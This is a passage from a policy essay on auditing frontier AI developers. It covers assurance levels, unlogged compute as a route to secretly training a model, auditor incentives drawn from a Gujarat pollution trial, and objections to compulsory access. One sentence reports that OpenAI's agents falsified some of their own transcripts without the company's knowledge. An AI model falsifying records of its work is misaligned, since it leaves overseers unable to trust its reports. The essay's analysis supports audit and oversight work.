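AAL-1 is roughly the best that outside assessors had achieved when the paper appeared in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, so the audit might catch a model that fails a test its developer said it would pass. At AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's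 statements and looks at risks across the organisation. This gives the auditor a fair chance of noticing that staff do not follow a published policy.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 do not yet exist in practice, because neither the techniques nor the organisations are ready. At these levels, the auditor would take progressively fewer of the company's assertions for granted and would cover all its relevant systems and processes. The auditor could rule out materially significant deception only at AAL-4, because at any lower level it still accepts some claims on the company's word, and a company that wanted to deceive would lie in those claims.

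Computing power shows how demanding AAL-4 would be. Take an invented company with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second. In 90 days they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 operations

The American state laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. If the company's logs account for 85% of the chips' time, the missing 15% is about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to secretly train a model that the laws would cover. To rule this out, the auditor would have to account for more than 87% of the time. Because the company wrote the logs, the auditor would also need a measurement that the company could not alter, perhaps from the chips themselves. Even an honest company's logs would not be enough, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts without the company's knowledge.

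The paper also warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions are no longer met. Illinois's annual report has no such mechanism.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, in western India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). State rules already required such plants to get a yearly pollution audit from a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. The researchers left about half the plants under that system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated a random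 sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. If every plant they reported really was over the limit, then so were 56% of the plants with clean reports (52 of every 93), which made a clean report almost no evidence of compliance. The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants audited under the reforms went on to reduce their pollution.

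Illinois's ban on tying auditors' pay to results removes the crudest incentive to go easy on a company, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It also proposes a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the PCAOB.

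The trial is an imperfect guide to AI audits. The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the results do not clearly show how much each contributed. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors to assign among them, whereas there are few frontier AI developers and few people competent to audit them. A second team can measure the same chimney and get a comparable reading, but an AI company may have changed its system before a second team arrives, and that team would need the same access as the first. Repeat checks might still be worth trying on a few important findings. In Illinois they would need a change in the law, because the state has no explicit right even to the full report.

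### Objections to compulsory entry

Security is the most serious worry. An evaluator who can switch off a model's safeguards could misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues also note that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and some of its design. They suggest precautions familiar from other industries, including temporary accounts, access limited to what each person needs, logs of everything the evaluator opens, escorts and reading rooms on site.

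Some of these precautions are easier to take on the company's premises than elsewhere. For this reason, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". The company keeps control of the model and doesn't have to send it over a network, where an evaluator's carelessness with a password might expose it. Encryption can in principle let outsiders test a model they cannot see, but in March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered some of these techniques far from ready for large models.

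They thought on-site evaluation was politically unfeasible because governments might regard foreign inspectors as spies or as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and because AI had no equivalent of the IAEA. They proposed voluntary visits in the meantime. Private American nonprofits have since made such visits to OpenAI and Anthropic. The sovereignty objection is strong against, say, European officials entering an office in San Francisco, but weak against American officials, who already examine American banks.

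Confidentiality agreements do not fully remove the risk that auditors will carry trade secrets to rivals, because auditors will still remember what they learned. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already accept this risk with financial auditors and security testers. Hosts of nuclear inspections have used managed access to protect particular details instead of refusing entry. An AI company could likewise withhold its model's design but let auditors read its incident records.

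Charnock and colleagues add that companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires, so the benefits might outweigh the costs. This gives only limited support for compulsory entry, because a company that volunteers also negotiates the terms and can refuse the parts it finds most expensive.

Few people have the expertise to audit AI companies, and a law that requires audits before enough auditors are trained may produce box-ticking. The six signatories of the Accord are all due to hire auditors by the same day. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests accreditation, and consortia in which organisations pool their specialists. Strict independence rules further reduce the number of eligible auditors. Illinois's Act does not define the "financial interest" that would disqualify an auditor, so even METR's free use of companies' models might count. The inspected company also has few experts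 who can find the documents and answer auditors' questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to manage this work and follow standard procedures instead of negotiating each visit separately.
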